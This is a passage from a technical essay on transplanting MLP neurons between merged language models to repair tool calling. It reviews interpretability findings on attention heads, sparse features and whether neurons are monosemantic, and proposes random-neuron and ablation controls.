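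Attention heads account for a good part of that preference. When Wu and colleagues swapped the outputs of single components between requests for different tools, two attention heads in the middle of Gemma 3 4B had the largest effects. The strongest MLP layers had smaller effects than the strongest heads in that model, and about the same effects in Qwen3-4B. ARM copies only MLP neurons, so a transplant could fail to repair much of the damage to tool choice. Attention outputs also mattered in the experiment described earlier, where 17 heads restored safe medical advice.

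ARM can also miss important neurons because of when they are active. A language model chooses each token from its state at the previous token. If the role span starts at the first token of a tool call, the neurons that led the model to start the call were active one token earlier, and ARM doesn't count that activity. The model chooses the tool within the span, but perhaps at only one or two tokens out of 40, so the average gives that choice little weight.

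A neuron can be active without having an effect, and a model's state can likewise contain information that the model doesn't use. Wu and colleagues could read the correct tool from the states of Gemma and Llama base models that were poor at writing the tool call. But a separate program that saw only the user's request identified the tool about as well, so the states may have reflected what the request was about rather than a choice of tool that later training teaches the models to act on.

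Reordering the tools in the prompt separates these explanations, because it can change the model's answer while the request stays the same. When the answer changed, the reading from Gemma 3 4B matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. The reading from Qwen3-4B matched each answer 76 times, so it didn't follow the model's actual choice, even though pushing the same kind of state changed that choice.

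Two other studies looked for tool calling in learned features, which are patterns that a second, specially trained model extracts from activations. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning and found a compact set of features, specific to the trained version, that affected its ability to call tools. Even a single feature can involve many neurons, so this doesn't show that copying a few neurons would be enough.

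In *Same-Size Capability Transfer Reveals a Performance–Localization Tradeoff in Deterministic Function Calling*, Uyar tried to move tool calling from a trained 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to the untrained version. Uyar trained small add-ons for one MLP layer to reproduce the difference between the two models' outputs, rather than copying neurons. A sparse add-on used only 16 of its 256 features at a time, while a dense one of almost equal size had no such limit. The test had 1,920 requests.

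| Version | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.8% |
| Trained donor | 17.8% |
| Sparse add-on, mean of three runs | 16.6% |
| Dense add-on, mean of three runs | 21.8% |
| One fixed direction added, single run | 10.8% |

Uyar describes the result as a trade-off between performance and localisation. The dense add-on performed better, but the sparse one was easier to analyse. In one run, a single feature of the sparse add-on kept 47 percent of the gain, compared with an average of 11 percent for randomly chosen features. This difference is evidence of some real structure, though most of the effect needed the other features.

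However, the add-ons did not transfer the donor's learned skill. A third of the test renamed the tools and their arguments, and the donor got 53.4 percent of those requests right. The untrained model got 1 of 640 right, and so did each version with an add-on. Under a looser score that ignored extra text, the add-ons raised the untrained model from 14.1 percent to at most 18.1 percent, while the donor scored 62.8 percent. In the other two thirds of the test, no available tool could handle the request, so the correct response was to call no tool. Nearly all of the add-ons' gains came from these requests, on which the donor scored zero.

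So the add-ons matched or beat the donor's total by doing something the donor never did. In the run that Uyar analysed, they also reduced the share of outputs that a program could not read from 20.4 percent to 4.8 percent with the sparse add-on and 8.8 percent with the dense one. A higher total score after a transplant therefore does not prove that the donor's skill has moved. Showing that requires checking whether the recipient now succeeds on the same tasks as the donor.

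### Are single neurons meaningful units?

Copying neurons makes most sense if each one has a fairly specific function. For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted this. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate models designed to untangle these patterns into features.

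The opposing case became much stronger in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from early audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does different things when positive and negative counts as two. About 7 percent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted.

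Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also affected the model most.

Part of the disagreement is about what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the running state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

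Learned features still seem to capture some concepts that single neurons do not. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer with a larger set of features, few of them active at a time. Many of the features were close copies of single neurons, and the most active neurons explained most of the model's computation. The remaining features varied between training runs, but many represented understandable concepts that no single neuron did.

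Researchers also disagree about how few neurons a model uses. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the 2.9 percent rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had reported. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Qwen3 family, the number rose from about 31,000 in the 0.6B model to 187,000 in the 14B model.

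These counts cover everything a model does at a token, so a single skill may need far fewer neurons. But ARM probably copied only about ten thousand neurons for each repaired skill, well below what even the smallest Qwen3 model needs for one token. A transplant of this size can adjust a computation that the backbone already performs but is unlikely to supply a whole computation that it lacks.

If the older view is right, a transplanted neuron brings unrelated functions with it, and some of the wanted skill remains in neurons the ranking missed. ARM's protection step would limit the damage only for tasks in the calibration set. If most neurons have one main function, an engineer could read descriptions of the selected neurons before copying them and exclude any unrelated to tool calls.

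But clean neurons would create a different problem for transplants. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pre-training. Their models had learned unusual behaviours such as responding to a hidden trigger, so the finding may not hold for agents trained on tens of thousands of transcripts.

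If it does hold, the neuron that helps write a closing brace exists in the base model, the specialists and the merge. Fine-tuning would mostly change when such neurons fire and how strongly. Some of that change is in a neuron's own gate and up rows, which ARM copies, and some is in earlier layers and attention, which ARM may not copy. So a neuron can have a clear meaning and a large effect on tool calls but carry little of what the specialist learned.

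### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is to copy random neurons, which Feng and colleagues did not do. Each random set should have the same number of neurons in every layer as the set chosen for copying by tracing, and should exclude the protected neurons. If random sets work as well, the gain comes from moving part of the network towards the specialist, not from using tracing to choose which neurons to copy.

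One random set would not be enough, because benchmark scores vary so much. With 19 random sets, the selected neurons would have a 1 in 20 chance of coming first if the selection made no difference. Running all 19 on τ-bench would take 3,135 episodes. A first test needing less compute would measure the probability each model assigns to the correct tool calls in unused transcripts, with full benchmark runs for only a few of the sets.

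Random neurons differ from the selected ones in several ways, so a further control should use neurons that match them more closely. One set could contain neurons whose weights differ as much between donor and backbone as those of the selected neurons, but which are barely active during tool calls. Another could contain neurons that are as active during tool calls as the selected ones, but whose weights barely differ. If copying the first set repairs the skill equally well, weight change matters more than activity. If copying the second set does nothing, that would confirm that activity alone is not enough. The NEX experiment partly made this comparison when it tested effective neurons against redundant ones.

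Selecting neurons by estimated effect would test activity against a stronger rival. Let $S$ be the log-probability of the correct next token and $h$ the running state after the neuron's layer. The effect of copying neuron $j$ is then approximately

$$e_j = \nabla_h S \cdot \delta_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change in the neuron's output defined earlier. The gradient $\nabla_h S$ measures how $S$ responds to small changes in the state. Averaged over the tokens of many tool calls, a positive $e_j$ predicts that the copy will help and a negative one that it will do harm. ARM's score can't make that distinction. The approximation treats each copy separately, so an engineer would still have to test groups of neurons together.

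Switching off the selected neurons in the specialist would show whether it depends on them. Setting them to zero could disrupt the model for unrelated reasons, so it is safer to set each one to its average activation, and to do the same with random neurons for comparison. A reverse transplant, which puts the backbone's versions of the selected neurons into the specialist, would reveal more. If the specialist's tool calls get worse, those neurons carry some of what merging damaged. If it performs as well as before, the damage is probably elsewhere, perhaps in attention, or other neurons can make up for the loss.

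The last control is to repeat the selection with different calibration data. Splitting ARM's 500 retail transcripts in half could show whether both halves yield the same neurons and the same improvement. Agreement would show that the ranking is stable, but neurons active on all text would also appear in both halves. A harder test would use transcripts with different tools, such as those for booking flights, and compare them with retail conversations that contain no tool calls. Neurons selected for both kinds of tool call, but not for the ordinary conversations, would be better candidates for a general tool-calling skill than neurons that respond only to talk about orders and refunds.
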